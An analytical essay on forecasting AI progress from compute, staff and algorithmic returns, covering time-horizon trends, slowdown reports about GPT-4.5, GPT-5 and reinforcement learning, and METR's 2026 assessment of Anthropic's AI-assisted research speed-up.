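Whitfill and colleagues start from two trends between 2019 and 2025. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months, and the compute developers used for research and training also grew at a steady rate. They then apply the Jones law with experiment compute as the only research input.

In a steady state, algorithmic efficiency grows r times as fast as experiment compute. If g_E is the growth rate of experiment compute, the accounting formula becomes

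g_Y = γ (g_C + r g_E)

If training and experiments each take a constant share of R&D compute, both grow at the same rate as the total:

g_Y = γ (1 + r) g_total

Halving the growth of total compute therefore halves both sources of progress. The forecaster doesn't need to know γ or r separately, because past horizon growth divided by past compute growth gives the whole factor. For example, if compute grew 3.7-fold a year while the horizon doubled every seven months, compute growth of 1.9-fold a year would make it double every 14 months. (Halving a growth rate here means halving its logarithm.)

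This works only if γ stays constant, which the comparison of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models was meant to check. Whitfill and colleagues fitted 30 data points with a single slope for both families and all benchmarks. Their "shared-slope R²" is the share of the variation within each group of points that this slope explains. It would be 1 if all the lines were straight and parallel. It was 0.906, and rose to 0.949 when they replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss.

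The fit is good, but most of the horizons were estimated from benchmark scores. Only the Llama horizons were measured directly on METR's tasks, and less carefully than usual. The comparison also holds algorithms fixed, so it can't show whether experiment compute drives algorithmic progress.

### How late the milestones would be

To project OpenAI's future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used the company's own spending forecasts to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that growth after 2030 would continue at the 2029–2030 rate, and that chips would keep improving as fast as they had since 2018. In this projection, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that.

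AI agents would then reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than the simple trend implies.

The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months, and the pace halves after five doublings. A milestone eight doublings away arrives 21 months late, and one eleven doublings away arrives 42 months late. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so it needs more doublings to reach one month.

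Falling returns would make the delays longer. In a variant of the model, Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grows, which fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better (an R² of 0.972). The delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability then rises from two years to seven, because each milestone requires more compute and more of that compute has to come from the years of slow growth. They treat their main results as a lower bound on the delay if returns are falling, and as an upper bound if returns are rising.

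The dates are already outdated. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, 3.8 doublings short of a working month of 167 hours. At the recent pace of four months per doubling, agents would reach one month around May 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. Even at seven months per doubling, they would reach it in 2028. The 80% horizon was only about one hour, 7.4 doublings short, so at the faster pace it would reach one month in the second half of 2028. A slowdown that year could still delay it. These dates could easily be wrong by several months because the measurement of Opus 4.6 was so uncertain.

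### Does experiment compute drive algorithms?

By making compute the only research input, Whitfill and colleagues also rule out a runaway acceleration driven by AI research labour alone.

In an appendix, they add staff, using an r of 0.95 and growth in OpenAI's staff of 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They also use a weight of 0.67 from Ho and Whitfill's study of OpenAI's budget, but they apply it to staff, while Ho and Whitfill applied it to compute. In the table, the difference has little effect if compute grows 3.7-fold a year.

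| Weight of compute in research | Loss if compute growth halves | Loss if staff growth halves | Loss if both halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.67 | 47% | 3% | 50% |
| 0.33 | 43% | 7% | 50% |

Staff growth matters little here because staff affect only algorithms, while compute affects both algorithms and training. Staff have also grown more slowly than compute, so halving staff growth is a smaller cut than halving compute growth. The result doesn't apply to a developer that loses half of its staff at once, which could slow research much more.

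The error could be larger if much algorithmic progress comes from ideas published elsewhere. If algorithms improved threefold a year regardless of a developer's compute, halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by only 27%.

The recent speedup in time-horizon growth is evidence against strict proportionality. When the horizon's doubling time falls from seven months to four, its yearly growth rises from 3.3-fold to 8-fold. In Whitfill and colleagues' data, OpenAI's compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so compute would also have had to grow about eightfold a year to explain the change. But Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows threefold a year. To make up the difference, the number of operations chips deliver per dollar would have to grow 2.7-fold a year, far faster than it does.

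METR's changes to its tasks may explain part of the faster growth, and the rest could come from reinforcement learning, better data or the work of AI agents. A forecaster who predicted the horizon from compute alone would have missed the faster growth.

### When AI does some of the research

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, extends METR's time-horizon trend but adjusts it for several influences. Slower growth in inputs slows the trend, while automation of AI research speeds it up. The trend could also speed up if each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. These influences could cancel out, so a steady trend doesn't prove that inputs are still growing at the old rate.

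In the model, experiment compute currently grows about threefold a year and human labour twofold. These rates are expected to fall to about twofold and 1.5-fold by 2030 if nobody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work. Ten times the experiment compute is estimated to multiply research effort by about 2.5, and a hundred times the human labour to multiply it by roughly three.

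On these figures, research effort grows about 1.83-fold a year now and would grow 1.45-fold in 2030, a 38% drop in its logarithmic growth rate. If algorithmic efficiency now triples every year, it would eventually only double each year.

Whitfill and colleagues' rule gives nearly the same result, a 37% loss, when compute growth falls from threefold to twofold. The agreement is partly a coincidence of the chosen numbers, but it also shows that leaving staff out of the model causes little error when hiring and chip purchases slow together, as they probably would if investors cut their funding.

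The effect of a slowdown depends heavily on when it starts. With one author's settings, AI fully automates a leading developer's coding in 2030. If training and experiment compute stopped growing at the start of 2027, this would happen in 2039. If they stopped growing at the start of 2029, it would happen in March 2031, about a year later than with no freeze. During a freeze, the developer buys no new chips but keeps those it has, so research slows gradually. By 2029, the developer would also have made most of the progress needed to automate its coding.

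In the model, AI research labour can offset a slowdown in two ways. AI coders carry out experiments faster, and AI systems with better "research taste" choose more useful experiments and learn more from each one.

More coding labour can only partly make up for a shortage of chips. The paper estimates that increasing coding labour a hundredfold only doubles research effort. Coding labour would have to grow an extra 4.6-fold every year to make up the difference between 1.83-fold and 1.45-fold growth. The paper also caps the total gain from coding labour at 15-fold, because experiments still need chips.

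Research taste can offset a shortage of chips more effectively, because it raises the value of each experiment. Progress could even keep accelerating without more compute if taste improved faster than ideas got harder to find. But the model's authors acknowledge that many of its values are intuitive guesses, and taste is especially hard to measure. One of them, Eli, put his own median forecast for automated coding at mid-2032 instead of the model's late 2030, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and data shortages.

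METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes the offset easier to calculate. In its model, research depends on labour and compute, and AI automates a growing fraction f of the work. If AI does its part almost instantly, people finish the whole project 1/(1 − f) times as fast.

Suppose compute has a weight of two thirds in research and labour one third. If the growth of experiment compute falls from threefold to twofold a year, labour has to grow by an extra factor of 2.25 each year to compensate. Raising automation from 80% to 91% would be enough in the first year, and raising it to 96% would be enough in the second. Each further year would require another large cut in the work left to people. METR's model never reaches full automation, so the offset gets steadily harder to sustain. The model took about 15 hours to build and write up, so its 2032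 date deserves less confidence than this general result.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strongly better AI speeds up the research that produces the next improvement. Acceleration can sustain itself, with no growth in staff or compute, if

r × (research effort gained per ECI point) × (ECI points gained per unit of ln A) > 1

They set r to 1. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency (one unit of ln A) adds about 6.5 ECI points, so each point would have to increase research effort by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

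To estimate the actual gain, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them no benefit, a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the left side of the condition 0.56.

This is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure overstates the benefit. The figure also covers only people's work, which is one part of the research input. If staff had a weight of one third, fourfold productivity would raise research effort by 59%, or about 3% per point. Feedback would then be about a fifth as strong as required.

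AI research labour can soften a slowdown in compute only if each gain in capability helps research more than the last. Slower growth in training compute means slower gains in capability, and so slower growth in AI research labour. If each gain helped research only as much as the last, halving the growth rates of staff, experiment compute and training compute would eventually halve the growth rate of AI labour and the pace of algorithmic progress.

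That may be happening. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of capability on research to keep rising, but they also describe how acceleration could be temporary. AI may quickly improve the parts of training where results are easy to check, such as code speed, until other parts limit progress. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

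### When investors choose the inputs

The models so far take the future growth of compute as given or derive it from trends. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the whole economy, instead calculates investment within the model. An imaginary planner divides resources among consumption, chips, research and other capital to make people as well off as possible over time. Better AI automates more work, which raises output and pays for more AI.

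Users can change the returns to research, the cost of expanding capacity quickly, the physical limits on chip efficiency, and how much compute full automation requires. They can also model investors as uncertain about that compute requirement and able to learn from results, which tends to reduce early investment.

This structure lets lower returns reduce inputs, a link that Whitfill and colleagues' model leaves out. But the investment it predicts is far from actual investment. In 2025, Epoch AI noted that the model made it optimal to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, and called that result dubious. The model also lacks detail on the years it takes to build factories and power plants, so it is a poor guide to when inputs will slow.

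### When will inputs slow?

An early forecast shows how hard this is to predict. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report from a Georgetown University research centre, examined OpenAI's finding that the compute of the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. If the trend had continued at constant prices, a single run would have cost more than the Apollo programme's annual budget by October 2024 and more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if chips became twice as cost-effective every two years, the GDP date would be delayed only to May 2027.

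Lohn and Musser concluded that OpenAI's trend would break within two or three years, if it hadn't already. They were right that it couldn't last, as Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found growth of only four- to fivefold a year. But Epoch AI has found about the same rate for notable models since 2010, so some of the apparent break may come from OpenAI's choice of models.

They also expected progress to depend more on algorithms and specialised applications than on ever larger budgets. Developers did improve their algorithms, but they also continued to increase training compute quickly, and the time horizon kept doubling. The forecast correctly ruled out an impossible trend, but it did not show how much growth would slow or how that would affect capability.

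Epoch AI's forecast of longer lead times raises a similar difficulty. If a trillion-dollar cluster arrives around 2035 instead of 2030, OpenAI's spending would take about ten years to grow as much as it would have in five on the old trend. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, horizon growth would fall by almost half on average, or somewhat less because chips also improve. Epoch AI accepts that the delay could be shorter. For example, companies can start seeking permits before funding arrives, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

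Developers can also delay a slowdown in training compute by using a larger share of their chips for training. Epoch AI expected them to keep raising training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years this way. The table shows why this can't continue, using an example in which total R&D compute starts at 100 units and grows 2.2-fold a year.

| Year | Total | Training | Left for experiments | Growth in experiments |
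|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 | |
| 1 | 220 | 50 | 170 | 1.9x |
| 2 | 484 | 250 | 234 | 1.4x |
| 3 | 1,065 | 1,250 | none | |

By the third year, training would need more chips than there are. Growth in experiments would slow much earlier, so algorithmic progress would weaken while training compute still seemed to be growing well. Whitfill and colleagues' rule doesn't apply in these years because it assumes constant shares of compute.

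Spending has not slowed so far. Epoch AI's November 2026 figures show Anthropic's compute spending growing fourfold a year, even faster than OpenAI's. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But these figures and OpenAI's $50 billion budget for 2026 can't be used to test the projection that Whitfill and colleagues used, because its slowdown begins only around 2028.

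Leading developers can't keep increasing their share of the world's AI compute forever. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of that compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% that year.

If the three developers had 25% of world compute capacity in 2025, and their compute grew fourfold a year while world capacity grew 2.5-fold, they would need more than the entire supply in 2028. If their compute grew threefold a year, they would need more than half of world capacity in 2029. Once they can't increase their share, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Under the proportional rule, going from fourfold to 2.5-fold growth would slow the horizon's growth by about a third, and going from threefold to 2.5-fold would slow it by about a sixth.

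Growth in the world's compute could fall too. Epoch AI sees some signs that additions of capacity have slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Epoch AI expects developers to reach the limit on the length of training runs around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029), which would have a smaller effect. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and longer runs account for a factor of 1.4 of that, growth would drop to about 3.2-fold once runs stopped getting longer, a 22% fall in the logarithmic rate. If experiment compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year and r is about 1, horizon growth would fall by only about 11%.

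Funding is harder to forecast. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, expects that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Repeating this decade's growth in training compute would then take until about 2050. The two forecasts are compatible because investors may pay for several more years of growth and then stop.

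According to the post, natural text is also likely to run out at about the same time, and reinforcement learning probably adds few abilities that a model doesn't already have. If that is right, fewer inputs and lower returns would come together, and a forecaster who blamed the whole slowdown on funding would overestimate how much progress would speed up once funding recovered.

Local opposition can delay data centres even when funding is available. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

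### Deliberate pauses

If developers slow down on purpose, as Amodei has urged, the effect on forecasts depends on whether they only stop using their chips or also stop acquiring more.

Suppose a developer's research input and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, with λ and β at 0.5. The developer stops all research for three months but keeps hiring and receiving chips, so when it resumes, its research input is as large as it would have been without the pause. One year after the pause began, its algorithms are 1.9 months behind where they would have been, and after two years they are 1.1 months behind. The gap shrinks because the developer returns with more resources than it had before the pause, and the easier ideas are still there to be found. If hiring and deliveries had also stopped, and later resumed at the old growth rate, it would remain three months behind.

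A developer that paused its research would keep paying for its chips and staff, so its spending records would show no interruption. A forecaster who relied on those records would see progress stop while inputs seemed to keep growing, and would conclude that returns had collapsed. To tell a pause from falling returns, forecasters therefore need records of the compute that researchers actually used.

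If the developer pauses only its large training runs, experiments can continue and algorithms keep improving. The next model arrives late, but it can use everything the researchers found in the meantime. A three-month pause of any of these kinds delays progress by at most about three months, which is less than the time horizon's recent doubling time. A lasting fall in the growth of compute delays each later milestone by more than the one before.

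## Were recent reports of a slowdown about inputs or about returns?

Reports that AI was running into limits drew wide attention in late 2024, when larger training runs disappointed their developers; in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5; and in November 2026, when a Stanford panel wrote that scaling was meeting constraints. Growth in the ECI and in METR's time horizon did not slow around any of these dates. Some inputs did grow more slowly, and one method of improving models may have begun to give lower returns, but there is little sign that returns fell across AI research as a whole.

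Developers can improve a model in several ways, and they tend to move compute to whichever gives the most improvement per dollar. Lower returns from one method therefore slow overall progress only if the other methods can't make up the loss. A forecaster would need to find that progress had slowed by more than the change in total research input can explain to show that returns to AI research as a whole had fallen.

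### Disappointment with larger pretraining runs

In late 2024, Bloomberg and The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had fallen short of the company's expectations, and that Google and Anthropic were having similar trouble. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, said that the gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. This account comes from News Anyway's *Are We Approaching Peak AI* (2026), an article by Anthropic's Claude, so its details deserve some caution.

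A model can fall short of expectations because returns have dropped or because the expectations were too high. To tell which, a forecaster has to compare the extra compute with the gain in performance.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Pretraining compute had grown roughly 100-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 but only about tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, according to *Notes and updates on GPT 5*. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, gave the same tenfold figure as the target. He also said that the run needed more compute than any single cluster could supply, as quoted by Lockwood in *GPT 4.5*.

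Pretraining compute grew about 100-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 but only about tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which is half as large an increase on a logarithmic scale. GPT-4.5 should therefore have been a smaller advance than GPT-4 even if returns hadn't changed. It also came after a shorter gap, but compute still grew more slowly. Going by release dates, it grew about 5.3-fold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and about 3.2-fold a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Part of the disappointment with GPT-4.5 was therefore due to slower growth in inputs.

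The best public evidence on returns comes from Meta, which released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months in 2024. They ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and used similar methods. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow fitted a trend to their pretraining compute and benchmark scores, then used it to predict how much a tenfold increase in compute over GPT-4 should raise scores. GPT-4.5 did about as well as predicted, or slightly better.

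This is good evidence against a collapse in returns to pretraining, but it could miss a moderate fall. The trend accounts only for compute, and OpenAI also had two years to improve its algorithms. If those improved 2.7-fold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for text prediction, effective compute rose about 70-fold. GPT-4.5 should then have scored well above the trend. If it only matched the trend, nearly half of the expected gain was missing. The Llama models are also an easy comparison, because capability rose unusually slowly with compute in that family.

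GPT-4.5 compared poorly with smaller models. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. GPT-4.5 was also expensive. Lockwood lists its price as 15 times GPT-4o's for input and ten times for output.

A comment on *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* estimates that GPT-4.5 took 100 to 200 times as much pretraining compute as two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, which makes the contrast larger still. Differences in design reduce the advantage to perhaps 70 to 140 times. But comparisons with newer models understate how much the extra compute helped, because those models also had better algorithms, and DeepSeek had trained R1 to reason before it answered. The comparisons show that other methods had become more efficient, but they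 can't show that a tenfold increase in pretraining compute improves a model less than it used to.

Overall progress was speeding up at the time, judging by METR's time horizon. The best explanation for the reports is that pretraining compute grew less than it had between earlier generations, and returns to pretraining may also have fallen modestly.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and officials in Washington soon took it for a failure and a sign that AI would not improve much more, according to *GPT 5 the reverse DeepSeek moment*. The post describes OpenAI's release as botched, but argues that the strongest versions of GPT-5 were the best models in their classes. Use of OpenAI's models also rose after the launch.

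The compute figures seemed to support the pessimists. If GPT-5 had continued the pattern of earlier generations, it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining, according to the publication Transformer. Instead it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to new post-training techniques. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Researchers then found new ways to train reasoning models, which made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. For example, if GPT-4.5 had cost $200 million in pretraining and $2 million in post-training, the new techniques would give the same performance with $20 million in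 pretraining and $2 million in post-training.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time and the compute for experiments. Post-training requires specially designed data and a lot of testing, which costs more on a larger model. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. Lower running costs may also have made a smaller model attractive, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered.

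GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of less than 1.6-fold a year. The largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, but the models they produced weren't clearly better. A forecaster who tracked the largest runs would therefore miss a sharp slowdown in the growth of training compute for the best models.

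Progress did not slow when growth in training compute did. The ECI was rising 14 points a year, and a tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points, so effective compute was growing about 8.6-fold a year. If training compute grew 1.55-fold a year, better algorithms would account for the remaining 5.5-fold, compared with 2.2-fold if training compute had been growing fourfold. By this accounting, GPT-5 came during a period of unusually high returns per unit of training compute.

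Some of that gain comes from the extra inference compute that reasoning models use, an input the accounts leave out. If a smaller model costs a tenth as much per token but writes 30 times as many tokens, each answer costs three times as much. It is also unclear how to count training text written by other models. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote some of its data.

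Two comparisons reduce these problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from 2025, took as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI used this and other GPT models without reasoning training to estimate that the compute needed for a given score fell two- to fivefold a year. GPT-5 can also match the coding and science test scores of o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, with about a third as many tokens. GPT-5 was therefore better than o3 even at equal inference compute, though it may have had more reinforcement learning.

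OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute was still rising, so the only input known to have fallen was compute for the final training run. OpenAI probably cut that because it had found a better use for the compute. The episode is weak evidence that returns to pretraining are falling, and it is no evidence that returns to AI research as a whole are falling.

### Is reinforcement learning running out?

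If post-training explains why progress continued, the next question is how long it can sustain that progress. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, argues that most of the easy gains have already been made.

Reinforcement learning teaches a reasoning model to reason better and enables it to make good use of much longer reasoning. Ord separates the two effects by comparing models at equal numbers of tokens. When Anthropic turned Claude 3.6 Sonnet into a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, better reasoning at the same length improved performance noticeably, but reasoning about 30 times as long improved it much more.

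He then uses OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, to compare inference compute with reinforcement learning compute. Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised o1's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the second slope is roughly half as steep, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. In a later chart covering o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase raised the score from about 26% to 88%, which supports this estimate.

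The comparison with pretraining is less direct. Earlier studies suggest that increasing training compute 100-fold helps as much as increasing inference compute 1,000-fold. Ord combines this with the o1 charts to estimate that reinforcement learning compute would have to grow a million-fold to match a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, the usual step between GPT generations.

At first, scaling up reinforcement learning improved models for little extra compute because developers had started with so little of it. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3 raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, or by 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point in July 2025.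 Ord expected another jump or two in reasoning beyond GPT-5, after which most gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which requires more compute for every answer.

A slowdown of this kind would be an input effect. In OpenAI's charts, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added about as many percentage points as the last, so the relation between this input and the score stayed the same. Further tenfold increases became too expensive. But a forecaster who recorded only total training compute would see an early 9% increase raise the score as much as a later 450% increase, and would report a collapse in returns.

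Ord's estimate seems to contradict Epoch AI's claim that tripling post-training is at least as useful as tripling pretraining. The main reason is probably that Ord holds the length of the reasoning fixed, while Epoch AI includes the benefit of longer reasoning. The table shows how much this matters for a developer that has spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on reinforcement learning and is deciding where to spend more. It gives the gain from each option as an equivalent number of doublings of pretraining compute, and treats all post-training as reinforcement learning.

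| Extra spending | On pretraining | On reinforcement learning, by Epoch AI's estimate | On reinforcement learning, by Ord's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $200 million | 1.0 | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| Second $200 million, after spending the first on reinforcement learning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

By either estimate, the developer should put the first $200 million into reinforcement learning, even though pretraining works as well as ever. An observer who saw pretraining budgets stop growing might conclude that pretraining had stopped working. For the second $200 million, pretraining is again at least as good an investment as reinforcement learning. Epoch AI expected pretraining runs to start growing again with GPT-6, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon be a large part of the budget. By one estimate, post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months, which would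 take it from 1% to 100% of pretraining compute in eight months.

The table also shows a real fall in returns per dollar. By either estimate, the best use of the second $200 million gains much less than the best use of the first. This fall will slow progress unless developers find another cheap method or raise their spending faster.

Developers may well find a more efficient way to do reinforcement learning. Ord's slopes describe one company's methods on one kind of problem, and developers have strong commercial reasons to improve efficiency and keep the results secret. But researchers had worked on reinforcement learning for decades before anyone applied it to language models, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that a tenfold gain in efficiency is coming. The case for continued progress is stronger if pretraining still works, as GPT-4.5's scores suggest, because developers could then return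 to it.

Progress has not slowed in the year since Ord wrote. This is evidence against an imminent slowdown, but it doesn't refute Ord, who expected longer reasoning to bring further gains. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. The capacity of its chips grew 2.6-fold, and more efficient use of them supplied the remaining factor of about 1.8. At that rate, developers could make reasoning 100 times longer in about three years if they used all the extra capacity for it. But they will need much of that capacity for new users and additional tasks, so the gains from longer reasoning will probably come more slowly.

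### The Stanford AI100 report

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford University, has a panel of experts assess the field every five years. Oxford professor Michael Wooldridge led the latest panel (Stanford HAI, *AI100*, 2026), whose report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026.

The panel credits scaling, meaning the use of ever more compute and data, with the main advances in generative AI since 2021. It now sees the approach "running into data and compute constraints" (quoted in Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). The constraints are a shortage of new, high-quality data and the excessive cost of compute for frontier models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*. The panel expects developers to rely more on better algorithms,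 smaller models and longer reasoning.

This claim is about one method, and the panel doesn't report that progress has slowed. It calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and tells readers to expect as many surprises in the next five if that pace continues.

The data shortage is a shortage of an input. Data Stewards' *AI summer, data winter* cites projections in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that high-quality human text could run out between 2026 and 2032. How soon this affects a developer depends on how much text it has already used. Under the Chinchilla rule, ten times the text supports a model ten times as large, which takes 100 times the compute to train. A developer that has used a tenth of the suitable text could therefore raise its training compute 4.5-fold a year for about three more years. After that, the shortage of text could look like lower returns to compute.

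The cost of compute is harder to classify. Even if every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability, each one costs about ten times as much as the last, apart from savings on cheaper chips. A developer can therefore exhaust its budget without any fall in γ. Compute may also seem too expensive because the resulting models don't earn enough, and the panel writes that "AI is not yet paying its way". But weak earnings don't imply weak technical returns, since a better model might fail to make money because customers are slow to use it or competitors charge less.

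There was little sign of a worldwide compute shortage when the report appeared. The 2.6-fold growth in chip capacity roughly matches the rate of the previous two years. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, which are Google-designed AI chips, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. A single quarter's shipments can be misleading, and some developers may still be unable to get the chips they want. The panel's warning makes more sense as a forecast that compute can't keep growing this fast than as an explanation of what has happened so far.

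Sara Hooker, a panel member, has made a more direct argument about returns. According to News Anyway, she points out in her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that smaller models have been overtaking larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for instance, outscored the year-old Falcon 180B with about 1/22 as many parameters. The gap in training compute could be much smaller than 22-fold, because a developer can train a small model on more text. Still, the comparison shows that later methods got more out of each parameter, which is a rise in productivity. It doesn't show what would have happened if Meta had used its newer methods on a model of Falcon's size.

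The 2026 AI Index seems to contradict the panel. According to OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report*, the Index describes AI capability as accelerating rather than levelling off, partly because scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. One test score is weak evidence of the overall pace, especially when developers may have tuned their models for that kind of task. The two Stanford publications can also both be right, because capability can keep its pace while scaling slows if developers replace some of the growth in compute with better algorithms. The accounts will then show lower input growth and higher productivity.

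## What explains the change of pace measured at Anthropic since October 2025?

Outsiders could not fully explain those episodes because they lacked the developers' input data. METR had much of that data when it studied the opposite case, a speed-up at Anthropic. On 5 November 2026 it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the increase. The evidence for a speed-up is fairly good, but the 80% estimate depends on reasoning that Anthropic mostly redacted.

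### What METR could see

METR's staff examined Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae. METR's list of what they received, which Zvi quotes, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on running AI agents, and past algorithmic efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning. Anthropic also told them which employees had contributed to which advances, and they interviewed about 15 staff. Outsiders have hardly any of this information about a leading developer.

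Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and it could redact any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, writing that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster.

Even full publication might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it. Members of METR's team also disagreed to some extent, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

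### How large was the speed-up?

METR's main measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). For example, if they had been rising by 14 points a year, they would now be rising by about 27.

Much of the recent evidence comes from three unreleased models, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express. An analyst has to date released and unreleased models in the same way, because release delays can distort the pace. If two models finish training a year apart, dating the older one by its release three months later and the newer one by the end of its training shortens the gap to nine months, which makes the pace look a third faster than it was.

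The 95% interval leaves out uncertainty about the method of analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks. At 1.1 there would be almost no speed-up to explain. Overall, METR judges the figure to be about 2, but would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. If AI assistance had sped up every developer equally, including them would have made little difference, so Anthropic probably sped up more than its competitors. It may use AI more effectively in research. It may also have been catching up with methods that other developers already had, which would take less research of its own. The difference could also be due to chance, because a single developer releases few models.

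Anthropic's own estimates rose during the autumn. Zvi notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, compared with 1.7 in a later card and 1.9 in METR's report. The rise would fit a pace that is still increasing, but the three estimates share most of their data, so they don't independently confirm one another.

### Could more compute explain it?

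METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. A rough calculation makes this believable without the internal records. This assumes that the AECI works like the public index, on which tenfold more compute adds about 15 points, and that Anthropic's pace rose from 14 to 26.6 points a year. Training compute growth would have had to jump from, say, 4-fold to 28-fold a year to supply the extra 12.6 points. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's spending on research compute grew about fivefold. Only a huge shift of chips from experiments to training runs could have made up the difference, and METR would probably have seen it.

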